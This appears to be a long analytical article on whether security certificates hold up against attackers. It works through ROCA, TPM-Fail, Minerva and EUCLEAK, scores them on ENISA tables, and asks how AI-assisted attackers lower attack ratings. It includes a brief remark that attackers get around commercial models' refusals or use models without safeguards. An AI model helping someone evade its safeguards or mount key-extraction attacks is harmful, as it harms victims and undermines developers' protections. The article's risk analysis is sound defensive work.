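A formal proof about software has almost the same form as the claim behind a certificate, but without the limit on effort:

*For every attack a that model M allows, product T as described in M performs its security functions F.*

There is no X, so the result also covers attacks within M that no human would think of. Computers can check such proofs, so the reader doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote them. None of the three comes closer than this to guaranteeing that a real program can resist superhuman attackers.

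The weakness is the assumption that M matches the real system. Researchers had proved the security of the handshake that Wi-Fi devices use to agree on a key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it by making a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat, and let them decrypt traffic. Their attack didn't contradict the proof, because the model didn't include when a device installs its key.

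Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about hardware. Meltdown, a processor flaw disclosed in January 2018, let ordinary programs on many Intel computers read memory belonging to the operating system. A proof that the operating system's code was correct would have stayed valid, but its assumption about the processor was false. Developers can add the missing detail to their next model, but they can't prove that the model omits nothing else, and a superhuman attacker would presumably be good at finding omissions.

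### How to word the claim

No scheme in the table claims resistance beyond the best-resourced human attackers, and most certificates don't cover even those attackers. The top Common Criteria grade can leave flaws that a criminal group could exploit, FIPS 140 doesn't measure attackers, and US nuclear plants don't have to be built to withstand enemy states. Only SL5 clearly aims to resist the most capable states, and nobody can yet get a certificate for it. The wording of IEC 62443 might cover them too, but its requirements are a checklist.

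The sentence also leaves out the mathematical results, some of which cover every attacker under stated assumptions. It can't extend to secret schemes either. Governments approve equipment for classified information under partly classified rules, so outsiders can't check what those rules claim.

It would be more accurate to say that no major public scheme certifies a product or site, as built and used, against attackers more capable than the best-resourced human ones, and that most cover only much weaker attackers. Anyone who cites a proof or a key length as an exception should state its assumptions in the same sentence, for example "secure against unlimited computing power if the detectors work as specified".

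## Have certified products held against the attackers they were certified to resist?

Certified products have not always withstood the attackers they were certified to resist. In 2017 and 2024, researchers published attacks on chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, and the chips' certificates appear to have covered both attacks. Other cases are harder to judge, because an attack can succeed without contradicting a certificate.

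Suppose that someone extracts the secret key from a certified chip. There are three possibilities:

- The attack takes no more effort than the certificate covers, and it defeats something the laboratory evaluated. The certificate was wrong.
- The attack takes more effort than the certificate covers. The chip had a residual vulnerability, which the rules allow.
- The attack uses a function, setting or environment that the evaluation left out. The certificate made no claim about it.

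All three can harm the buyer equally, but only an attack within the bound shows that the certificate was wrong. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera whose certification report assumes that attackers can't connect anything to its local network, so hacking the camera over that network wouldn't prove the certificate wrong.

### ROCA: weak RSA keys

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can compute the private key. Infineon's software library chose primes with a recognisable structure, which made them much easier to find. The attack, called ROCA, needs only the public key, so the attacker doesn't need physical access to the chip. CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), from the Masaryk University laboratory that helped discover the flaw, estimates the cost of rented computing at $20,000 to $40,000 to break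 a 2048-bit key and $40 to $80 to break a 1024-bit key.

The flaw had been in devices certified at EAL5+ and under FIPS 140-2 since at least 2012 and went undetected for about five years. Nemec and colleagues (2017) found it by studying the statistics of keys exported from smartcards, without reverse-engineering a chip. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, their paper, reports about 760,000 confirmed vulnerable keys and estimates that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

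Tracing those devices was difficult. Janovsky and colleagues link the flaw directly to 16 Common Criteria certificates and find 119 more that refer to them, often because one certified product contains another. Estonia's identity cards used the library, but the government learned of the problem only in early September 2017, shortly before local elections with online voting. An incident report sent to all EU members in June had named other products.

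By a rough score on ENISA's smartcard tables, ROCA is an attack that products certified at AVA_VAN.5 should resist. Finding the attack scores 14 points, assuming it took an expert (5), more than four months (6) and specialised equipment (3), with no points for public information or a few cards. Breaking a 2048-bit key takes at most 17 days on 1,000 rented machines, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017). If a proficient person can do that with the researchers' instructions, repeating the attack adds 12 points (6 for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for equipment). The total is 26, and AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to attacks that score below 31. Two of the affected chip certificates claimed that grade, according to a list in *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024).

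Common Criteria doesn't assess the mathematics of cryptographic algorithms, but the fault lay in how Infineon's product made its RSA keys, not in RSA itself. CRoCS notes that keys from OpenSSL, another library, were unaffected. The certificates named Infineon's RSA library as an optional part of the chip. Even *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), from the company RSA, concedes that anyone with few resources or little know-how could carry out the attack.

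### TPM-Fail and Minerva: signatures that leak through timing

Two groups published similar attacks in 2019 that recover keys from ECDSA, a common digital signature algorithm, by measuring how long a chip takes to sign.

In TPM-Fail, Daniel Moghimi, Berk Sunar and colleagues attacked trusted platform modules (TPMs), which store a computer's keys. By timing fewer than 40,000 signatures, they recovered the key from an STMicroelectronics TPM that had both a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+ and a FIPS 140-2 certificate. They identified one affected Common Criteria certificate, issued in 2018, and Janovsky and colleagues later found six.

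This attack was probably within the Common Criteria bound too. It needs only standard equipment, so finding it would score 12 points for an expert who took more than four months, and repeating it would add 7 for a proficient person who did so within a day. The total of 19 is well below the 25 points that AVA_VAN.4 requires on the smartcard scale. Roche gives AVA_VAN.4 as the grade for Infineon's TPMs, and STMicroelectronics probably claimed the same. The FIPS certificate is harder to fault, because FIPS 140 laboratories didn't have to test for timing leaks.

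Minerva shows how one flaw can count differently against different certificates. Jan Jancar and colleagues recovered a key from the Athena IDProtect smartcard with about 2,100 signatures. The card had a FIPS 140-2 certificate and a Common Criteria certificate from 2012, seven years before the attack. Its cryptographic functions came from an Atmel library with its own certificate, issued in 2009. Janovsky and colleagues explain that Atmel described a secure and a fast set of functions in its security target, and warned there that the fast ones had no protection against power analysis. The card's developer had probably used the fast ones by mistake.

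Atmel's certificate was right, since it included no such claim for the fast functions. The card's Common Criteria certificate was wrong if its evaluation covered ECDSA signing, because the card's evaluator has to check that a certified library is combined correctly with other software. Another 32 certificates refer directly to the suspect versions of the library, and any of the products they cover could contain the same mistake.

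### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

EUCLEAK is the most troubling case for the top grade. Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, found that the time taken by one step of ECDSA in Infineon's library depended on secret data. An attacker who records the chip's electromagnetic signals for a few minutes can recover the key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for signing in to online accounts. With the key, the attacker can make a copy of the device that works for the targeted account.

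The vulnerable library went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 between 2010 and 2024. Roche estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years. One laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, tested all the chips.

Roche's paper gives enough detail for a fuller score on ENISA's tables:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | more than four months: 6 | under a day: 3 |
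| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Copies needed | under 10: 0 | one: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Special test samples | restricted: 2 | not applicable |
| Total | 16 | 9 |

The project took two years, with long breaks. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus €30,000 for a better oscilloscope that Roche considers unnecessary. The 2 points for samples are for a cheap smartcard from another company, Feitian, which Roche used to learn how the library worked. The card contained a similar Infineon chip and let users load their own keys. ENISA calls such a card a "sibling product" and rates it as restricted if anyone can buy it but it isn't publicly known to be a suitable substitute.

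The total is 25, six points short of what AVA_VAN.5 requires. But the assumptions about repetition are open to question. Roche's 24 hours of computing is on the boundary between two time bands, and Roche thinks better software could cut it to under an hour. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a later attempt by a team at the security company NCC Group to repeat the attack from the published research. The team built its own probe and captured the relevant signals within two weeks, but ran out of time before recovering a key.

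If an expert needed up to a month to repeat the attack, the total would be 30, still one point short of a pass. Counting the discovery as the work of experts in two separate fields would raise it to 32, and the chips would pass. Roche is the paper's only author, so counting one expert seems more accurate, and EUCLEAK was probably an attack that chips certified at AVA_VAN.5 are supposed to resist. The laboratories used earlier versions of the tables for these certificates, so the score is only a guide.

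The same flaw could be an allowed residual vulnerability in an Infineon TPM certified at AVA_VAN.4, because the attack's total of 25 is exactly the minimum for that grade. Roche saw similar signals from a TPM but didn't carry out the full attack on one. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI has since issued three new certificates for TPMs with corrected software and says that German identity cards are not vulnerable. Roche didn't test any passports but names several developers of passport software that use Infineon's library.

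| Case | Certification | Effort to get one key | Time undetected | Certificates involved | Verdict on the Common Criteria claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | AVA_VAN.5 on some chips; FIPS 140-2 | up to $40,000 of computing for 2048 bits | about 5 years | 16, and 119 that refer to them | wrong at AVA_VAN.5 |
| TPM-Fail | EAL4+; FIPS 140-2 | fewer than 40,000 timed signatures | about a year after the 2018 certificate | 6 | probably wrong |
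| Minerva | Common Criteria; FIPS 140-2 | about 2,100 timed signatures | about 7 years | 2, and possibly 32 others | right for the library; wrong for the card if ECDSA was in scope |
| EUCLEAK | AVA_VAN.5, or AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs | minutes of access and about €10,000 of equipment | about 14 years | about 80 evaluations | probably wrong at AVA_VAN.5, unclear at AVA_VAN.4 |

### Vulnerabilities across 5,356 certificates

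These four cases became well known because they were serious, so they can't show how often certified products fail. Janovsky and colleagues looked more broadly, at the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their tool, sec-certs, also collects FIPS 140 documents, but they analysed vulnerabilities only for Common Criteria.

The tool extracts each product's name, version and assurance requirements from the documents. It then searches the US National Vulnerability Database for entries with the same vendor, a matching version and a similar name, and assigns their vulnerabilities to the product. When the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

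At least one vulnerability was found for 362 certificates, or 7% of the total. That share is probably too low, because only 684 certificates could be matched to a product entry. More than half of those had a vulnerability, but that share is probably too high, since products with reported flaws are more likely to have an entry. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The rest were already public, and the certification documents often don't show whether the certified version included a fix. In one case, a vendor did not fix three publicly known flaws until three years after certification.

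The researchers then tested whether products with stricter requirements had fewer or milder vulnerabilities. They counted only vulnerabilities disclosed while the certificate was valid and measured severity on the standard CVSS scale. In this table, −1 means that a higher grade always goes with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 means no relationship.

| Requirement | Correlation with number | Correlation with average severity |
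|---|---|---|
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| EAL as a whole | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products with higher AVA_VAN grades tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. The correlation between grade and severity was −0.34, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in rank, though Janovsky and colleagues call the link strong.

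The figures also don't show that the stricter requirements caused the difference. The EAL packages raise most of these requirements together, so it is hard to separate the effect of attacking a product from that of keeping good records of its versions. The figures for record-keeping were slightly better than those for vulnerability analysis. Careful developers may also be more willing to seek high grades, and simple products can reach them more easily. The number of reported flaws depends partly on how many researchers look for them. The positive figures for flaw remediation weren't evidence of the effect being tested for, and might arise because vendors with a good process for handling flaws also report more of them.

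The study is least informative about the top grade because its correlations leave out smartcards, which make up most of the products that claim to resist High attackers. The researchers excluded them because the smartcard industry rarely reports flaws to the database. They had found only two smartcard vulnerabilities, ROCA and an earlier attack by NinjaLab on chips like the one in Google's Titan security key.

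The study's data also can't be used to sort vulnerabilities into the three kinds of failure, because the study treats every part of a product as if the laboratory had evaluated it, and CVSS scores don't measure attack potential. Outsiders often can't sort them either. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 official certificate updates for products with known vulnerabilities. According to several of the updates, the flaws were outside the evaluated scope, but the reasons are in a confidential report.

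### How practitioners defend certification

People who work in certification have several replies to cases like these. One is that evaluators find many flaws before a product goes on sale, and the public sees only those they missed. This is plausible, especially for smartcards, where laboratories spend months attacking each new chip. Kondziela, who doesn't evaluate chips for certification, calls Infineon's chip "one of the hardest targets out there". Roche declined Infineon's offer to test its fix, trusting the evaluators instead because their laboratory could see the source code and NinjaLab couldn't.

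But outsiders can't measure this benefit. Laboratories usually keep their methods and results confidential, and flaws that a developer fixes during an evaluation rarely become public. A product can receive the same certificate whether its evaluation led to fixes for 50 serious flaws or none. Janovsky and colleagues also point out that vendors pay the laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail.

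Few such failures are known among thousands of certificates, but a single flaw can affect a large share of the market. There could also be many more that nobody has found, since finding one may take an outside researcher years.

Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation for EUCLEAK. If 80 independent evaluations had each had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been under 2%. Either each evaluation had a much smaller chance than that, or the later ones mostly reused the earlier ones' methods and assumptions. The second explanation seems likely, since one laboratory did all the testing. Either way, a buyer shouldn't treat 80 certificates for related chips as 80 separate pieces of evidence.

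Practitioners also argue that many vulnerabilities hardly matter. *Security certification research highlighted at the International Common Criteria Conference* (Ukrop, 2025) reports that Vincent Danen, head of product security at the software company Red Hat, told the 2024 conference that vendors should concentrate on flaws that are harmful and likely to be exploited. EUCLEAK partly supports his point. Roche advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because phishing is a much more common danger than a thief with an oscilloscope. But this is a weak defence of a certificate at AVA_VAN.5, which claims resistance to exactly that kind of thief.

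The strongest reply is that certification improves after failures, because new attacks are added to ENISA's catalogue and score lower once they are established. A chip with the EUCLEAK flaw should therefore be less likely to pass today. In 2026 BSI certified a newer Infineon chip at AVA_VAN.5 after an evaluation by the same laboratory (BSI, *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001*, 2026). The laboratory knew about the flaw by then.

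Evaluators can be slow to learn from published attacks. TPM-Fail and Minerva showed in 2019 that timing leaks in ECDSA could expose keys on certified chips, yet evaluators missed another such leak in Infineon's library for five more years. That leak was in a step that had looked safe, though. Roche quotes researchers who wrote in 2020 that they knew of no attack on that type of calculation.

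## What does AI do to the ratings?

AI can lower an attack's score by supplying work, skill or knowledge that a human attacker would otherwise have to provide. In the general Common Criteria tables, time, expertise and knowledge of the product account for up to 38 of the 57 possible points. Access and equipment account for the other 19, and AI affects them less. A product deserves the top grade, AVA_VAN.5, only while every successful attack on it scores at least 25. If AI brings an attack below 25, the certificate overstates the product's resistance even though the product hasn't changed.

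### Time

*Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), a statement to the US House of Representatives by Google's vice president in charge of threat intelligence, describes the clearest case from real attackers. Criminals had used an AI model to help find a flaw unknown to the vendor and to build a working attack on it. They planned to use the attack on many victims, but Google and the vendor fixed the flaw first. This was the only confirmed case as of June 2026, though Joyce expected that attackers were already using other attacks developed this way. A North Korean group had also sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits, and built up a collection that would have been impractical to manage by hand.

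Test results also support this. At the same hearing as Joyce, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by leading AI companies, reported that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking benchmark. He also reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK AI Security Institute had built. On various tasks that models attempted without help, he added, this version achieved more successes per token than any other model. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes and that users pay for, so success per token is closer to a measure of effort than a plain success rate is.

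These results are hard to turn into points. CyBench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and even the hardest took the fastest human team only about a day. In the general tables, an attack that takes a day or two scores 0 or 1 for time. Most of the points for time separate a week of work from six months, and a perfect score on CyBench doesn't show that a model can do work that would take an expert months. The cyber range is better evidence, because a model has to combine many steps to get through a network. Both results date from the first half of 2026, so they probably understate what attackers can do now.

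Another problem is how to count the time when many copies of a model work at once. Suppose a hundred AI agents attack a product around the clock for a week. The attack takes one calendar week, which scores 1 point. ENISA's guidance on security boxes instead counts hours of labour plus a third of unattended machine time. Under that rule, the agents' 16,800 hours count as 5,600 hours, or 140 working weeks, which would score 19 points in the general tables. If the other factors add up to 7, the product scores 8 points and fails every grade by the first method, but scores 26 and keeps the top grade by the second.

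Neither method seems right. Counting calendar time ignores 99 of the agents, and counting labour treats cheap computing almost as if it were a scarce human expert. A score based on the cost of running the agents would make more sense, but the tables don't include one.

### Expertise

Attackers don't necessarily need the best model. According to Joyce, they have found vulnerabilities with less sophisticated ones by building a harness, software around a model that gives it tools and makes it usable for a particular job. An attacker needs skill to build a good harness but may need very little to use someone else's.

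An evaluator could score an AI system's skill in at least three ways:

- Score only the human. Someone with no security training who gives instructions to an AI system is a layman and gets 0 points.
- Count the system as a member of the attacking team. If it works at an expert's level, the team gets 6 points.
- Treat the system as equipment. A model that anyone can buy or download is standard equipment and adds 0 points. A model that its developer keeps private is restricted, so it could count as bespoke and add 7.

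Scoring the human and treating the AI system as equipment probably fits the existing rules best, since an evaluator would treat any other attack tool that way. Oddly, though, the score of every attack that relies on a private model could then fall by 7 points as soon as a company puts that model on sale.

A layman may still fail where a more skilled user would succeed. Commercial models refuse some requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI say in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Someone has to get around such refusals or set up a model without them. The user may also have to recognise when the system has gone wrong. Assuming a proficient user, who scores 3, therefore seems more realistic for a difficult target.

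### Knowledge of the product

The tables give points for information that the developer guards, but an attacker can often work out the same information by reverse engineering the product. In a list of what it takes to find a software flaw, O'Donoghue asks whether the time score should include reverse engineering, so that knowledge of the product would no longer be a separate requirement. O'Donoghue notes that Common Criteria doesn't quite do this.

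AI could lower an attack's rating by replacing restricted information. Suppose a design document is available only under a non-disclosure agreement, which is worth 3 points, but a model can reconstruct the useful parts from the product's machine code in two days. The evaluator should use the route with the lower score, so the 3 points no longer count, and the total time may stay in the same band. CyBench includes reverse-engineering tasks, so a model that completes the benchmark has the basic skill, although competition programs are much smaller than most certified products.

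Some information isn't in the code. For example, an attacker can't recover a signing key from a product that contains only the matching public key, unless the cryptography is weak. Chips are also harder to study than software, because someone has to remove and photograph the layers of circuitry before an AI system can analyse them. AI should therefore reduce the points for software documentation much more than those for chip designs or secret keys.

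### Access

AI doesn't give an attacker more copies of a chip or more time alone with a cash machine. For products on the internet, access was often already worth 0 points.

A faster attack can still change the score for access, sometimes by a lot. For example, a two-week attack on a key that changes every week gets no score. If AI cuts the attack to three days, it becomes possible and gets an ordinary score, which may be low enough to fail the product. Attackers also have limited time between the announcement of a flaw and the installation of a fix. Joyce reports that they use AI to exploit flaws before users can install the fixes. ENISA has also warned that AI is shortening the time to exploitation, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026).

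AI also makes it easier to attack many targets at once. Joyce describes a group with suspected links to China that used an AI agent against technology companies in Asia. The agent mapped its target and switched between hacking tools by itself. An attack on one company scores the same however many others the attacker goes on to attack, so the tables don't reflect this advantage.

### Equipment and the factoring of RSA-896

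The CEM assigns 4 points to specialised equipment, and its examples include hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Events in September 2026 show that this example is now dated.

The company RSA once published a series of challenge numbers to track progress in factoring, the task of finding the two primes behind an RSA key. In 2020 researchers factored one with 250 digits (829 bits). This took tens of thousands of machines a few months, or the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core (*RSA-250 Factored*, 2020). Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the record was then broken twice in 16 days. Weis published the factors of the 896-bit number on 19 September in *RSA-896* (2026).

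Weis, who works at Anthropic, had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI models. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) puts the run at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of about 1,100 GPUs. A Japanese summary of Weis's announcement, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), adds that Claude also managed the computation. The computation ran as a low-priority job on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs. The underlying algorithm was no faster than before.

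Renting 30 GPU-years at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $530,000. An evaluator might give the fleet 4 points, by analogy with the linked PCs, or 7, because bespoke equipment includes anything very expensive. An AI company or a large cloud provider could run the same attack on its own idle GPUs for little more than the price of electricity. The tables have only one score for the attack, even though it would be expensive for almost everyone else.

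The time needed for larger keys follows roughly from the standard formula for the algorithm, the number field sieve:

*work(N) ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))*

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. Working full-time, 2,048 GPUs would need a little over five months. That agrees with the warning in Weis's announcement that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, which puts it out of reach of this method.

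The 1,024-bit case also shows how poorly the tables handle very large computers. Ten times as many GPUs would cut the five months to 16 days, assuming the work divides evenly. The score for time would fall from 17 to 4, while the score for equipment would rise by at most 3, so buying a bigger computer can lower the total.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents did more than adapt software. They worked with cryptographers to reduce the cost of forging signatures for 1,024-bit RSA keys, and found a cheaper way to factor the keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

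### Two attacks, rescored

Two invented attacks show how much these changes could matter under the general tables.

The software attack targets an industrial controller that engineers manage over a network. Without AI, an expert takes three months to find and exploit a flaw in the management interface. The expert needs a specialised protocol analyser, a few weeks of access to a working controller, and interface documents that the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. With AI, a layman gets the same result in under a week without the documents, because the AI system reconstructs what it needs from the controller's software. The attack still requires the analyser and moderate access to the controller, though for several days instead of a few weeks.

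The physical attack reads a secret key from a chip by probing its wiring. Without AI, experts in microelectronics and cryptography need two months, design information that the developer restricts to particular teams, a few dozen chips, and a bespoke machine that can cut and rejoin microscopic wires. With AI to interpret the images and measurements, one proficient person does it in just under a month. That person still has to run the machine and needs the design information and the chips.

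| Factor | Software attack | With AI | Physical attack | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | expert: 6 | layman: 0 | multiple experts: 8 | proficient: 3 |
| Elapsed time | 3 months: 10 | under a week: 1 | 2 months: 7 | 1 month: 4 |
| Knowledge | restricted: 3 | public: 0 | sensitive: 7 | sensitive: 7 |
| Access | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | specialised: 4 | specialised: 4 | bespoke: 7 | bespoke: 7 |
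| Total | 27 | 9 | 33 | 25 |
| Highest grade possible | AVA_VAN.5 | none | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.5 |

Without AI, the flaw in the controller is an acceptable residual vulnerability even at the top grade, but with AI it makes the controller fail every grade. That result depends heavily on how the evaluator scores expertise. If the user still has to be proficient, the total is 12 and the controller can get AVA_VAN.2. If the evaluator counts the AI system as an expert, the total is 15 and the controller can get AVA_VAN.3. The attack is the same in all three cases, and the CEM has no explicit rule for choosing between them.

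The drop from three months to under a week is the most doubtful assumption. If AI only cut the work to a month, a proficient user would score 15 in total, and the controller would still lose its top grade. That conclusion therefore doesn't require an AI system that can do everything.

The chip keeps its top grade under the general tables, but its total is the minimum for that grade. If the work took two weeks instead of a month, the total would be 23 and the chip would fail at AVA_VAN.5. It would also fail, with a total of 21, if AI reduced the design information needed from sensitive to restricted.

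For a chip, an evaluator would use ENISA's smartcard tables, and the result there is worse. Without AI, finding the attack scores 23 points: multiple experts (7), over a month (5), sensitive information (4), a few dozen chips (2) and bespoke equipment (5). If another expert (4) could then repeat it within a week (4) on one chip with bespoke equipment (6), that would add 14 points. The total of 37 is six points above the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires.

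With AI, finding the attack scores 16, because the expertise score falls to 2 and the time score to 3. Repeating it scores 12 if a proficient person can do it. The total is 28, and the chip fails. If repeating the attack still took an expert, the total would be 30, and the chip would still fail. Bespoke machines and scarce chips therefore protect a product less under these tables than under the general ones.

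### Cheaper attacks and new kinds of attack

In both examples, AI made a known attack cheaper. A superhuman attacker could also find a kind of attack that no evaluator would have thought to list. Suppose that *L* is the list of attacks a laboratory considered, *K* is the set of attacks that real attackers know, and *T* is the minimum score for the grade. The laboratory's conclusion and the buyer's need are then:

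*Laboratory: S(a) ≥ T for every successful attack a in L*

*Buyer: S(a) ≥ T for every successful attack a in K*

When AI reduces the resources needed for an attack already on the list, *S(a)* falls, and an evaluator can recalculate the total. A better table could handle this well. But when an attacker adds something to *K* that isn't in *L*, the evaluator has nothing to score, so changing the point values wouldn't help.

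Flaws of a known kind that evaluators missed, such as the timing leak behind EUCLEAK, fall between these two cases. An AI system could find many of these without being superhuman. Evaluators could have listed them, and can score them once somebody points them out.

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns attacks that now take less effort and flaws that had been missed. RSA-896 was factored with a published algorithm running on many machines. The criminals in Joyce's testimony used AI to find a flaw in ordinary software, and nothing in the description suggests a new kind of attack.

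Cryptography is the exception. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat and NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

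Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US agencies had said that the discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use", but that recent advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. They called the models responsible "Super Intelligence", but that name alone doesn't make a model a superhuman attacker.

Neither announcement identifies the algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. The NSA's guidance suggests a less drastic problem. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency recommends larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. The agency would be unlikely to recommend this if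 it thought RSA was about to collapse, although it may not have wanted to reveal how serious the weaknesses are.

Anthropic's separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, are easier to judge because the company published them. Outside cryptographers reviewed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new attack applies to some problems on structured lattices and needs a large quantum computer, but the computation it requires grows much more slowly than anyone had expected as one part of the structure gets bigger. The attack is useless in practice at the sizes NIST has standardised. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, and older attacks, which are also impractical, need much less computation.

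These discoveries are the best evidence so far that AI can find attacks evaluators wouldn't list. They don't prove that the attacks were beyond every human team. Intelligence agencies may have known of similar weaknesses, and outsiders can't compare the AI's methods with human work because the methods are undisclosed. The discoveries also concern the mathematics of algorithms, which Common Criteria evaluators don't assess.

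No comparable evidence has appeared for the parts of a product that evaluators do test. A clear example would be an AI system inventing a new way to extract a key from a chip, as Paul Kocher did in the 1990s by measuring timing and power use. Kocher's work shows that humans can surprise evaluators with a new kind of attack, so AI would make an existing problem worse.

### What stays scarce, and what defenders gain

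Some parts of an attack stay just as hard when the attacker has AI. The attacker still has to steal a particular passport or security key, and an attack that destroys a hundred chips still needs a hundred chips. Laboratory machines are expensive, and someone has to operate them. Products that an attacker can reach only in person should therefore lose fewer points than products on a network, though the smartcard example shows that they may still lose enough to fail.

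Developers and evaluators can use AI as well. Google's AI system CodeMender finds flaws in software and writes fixes for them, and Joyce says the company has used such tools on open-source software for years. If a developer finds a flaw before certification, it doesn't matter how easy AI would have made the attack. But Joyce thinks attackers may have the advantage in the short term, because organisations install fixes slowly.

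Evaluators of a product at EAL4 or above can see source code and design documents that most attackers can't, so the same AI system should find more flaws for them than for someone with only the finished product. With AI, a laboratory that usually spends three person-months on a chip could search much more widely for the same money.

Laboratories have to keep a developer's source code confidential, and many can't send it to a commercial AI service. They can run a model on their own computers, but the models available for this are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. A criminal has no such duty and can use whichever model works best.

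An AI system's failure to find an attack can also be useful evidence. Anthropic found no better attack using an ordinary computer on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG regards these results as meaningful support for the security of the unstructured systems. It asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Evaluators could do the same for products. "A leading model spent 10,000 hours on this chip and found nothing" would be more precise than anything in a certificate today, though a stronger model might still succeed.

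### How the certification community has responded

People who work in certification have started to discuss AI attackers, but the main scoring tables don't yet account for them. O'Donoghue's May presentation for GlobalPlatform lists AI agents as a new topic, but only under the time an attack takes. The controller example shows that AI can lower the expertise score almost as much as it lowers the time score, so a new method should deal with both.

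The International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), held in Rome from 28 September to 1 October, had a panel on how AI is changing the evaluation process, including vulnerability analysis and the "calculation of attack potential". The panel included officials from Italy and Japan, along with representatives of a testing laboratory and the chip maker Qualcomm. The ICCC's announcement of the panel, *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, lists data protection, unreliable AI analysis and the loss of evaluators' own skills as risks. The loss of skills could affect the ratings, because a laboratory whose staff rely on a model may miss whatever the model misses.

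The rest of the programme was mostly about other questions. ICCC lists a keynote from Cisco on modernising Common Criteria for AI and several talks on certifying products that contain AI. It also lists a talk on how laboratories and vendors can use AI, given by the head of evaluation at TÜV Informationstechnik, the laboratory that tested the EUCLEAK chips. None of these titles mentions attackers who use AI. The draft standard ISO/IEC 25959, which the panel's announcement mentions, is also about products based on deep learning.

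*Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025), a proposal from outside the certification world, tries to score the use of AI directly. It divides an attack into reconnaissance, preparing the malicious code, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. An analyst scores each step 0 if the attacker can get a ready-made AI tool for it, 1 if they can only get suitable training data, 2 if they can only generate such data automatically, and 3 if they can do none of these. The whole attack gets the lowest of the four scores. In the paper's example, a known flaw in the login page of a web application scores 0.

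This would work poorly for certificates. General-purpose models can now help with most steps of a software attack, so nearly every flaw would score 0. Taking the lowest score also makes an attack look easy when AI helps with only one step. An attacker might use AI to write a convincing email to a chip engineer and still have no way to read the key. To judge resistance, the evaluator needs to know how much effort the hardest steps still take.

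## How long does a claim about attackers stay true?

A certificate records how much effort the known attacks on a product took when the laboratory evaluated it. The effort those attacks require keeps falling, so an unchanged product can stop resisting the attackers its certificate covers.

The scoring rules show how this happens. Let *L(t)* be the successful attacks known at date *t*, and let *S(a, t)* be the points that attack *a* would score on that date. The cheapest known attack then scores

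*m(t) = the lowest S(a, t) for any attack a in L(t)*

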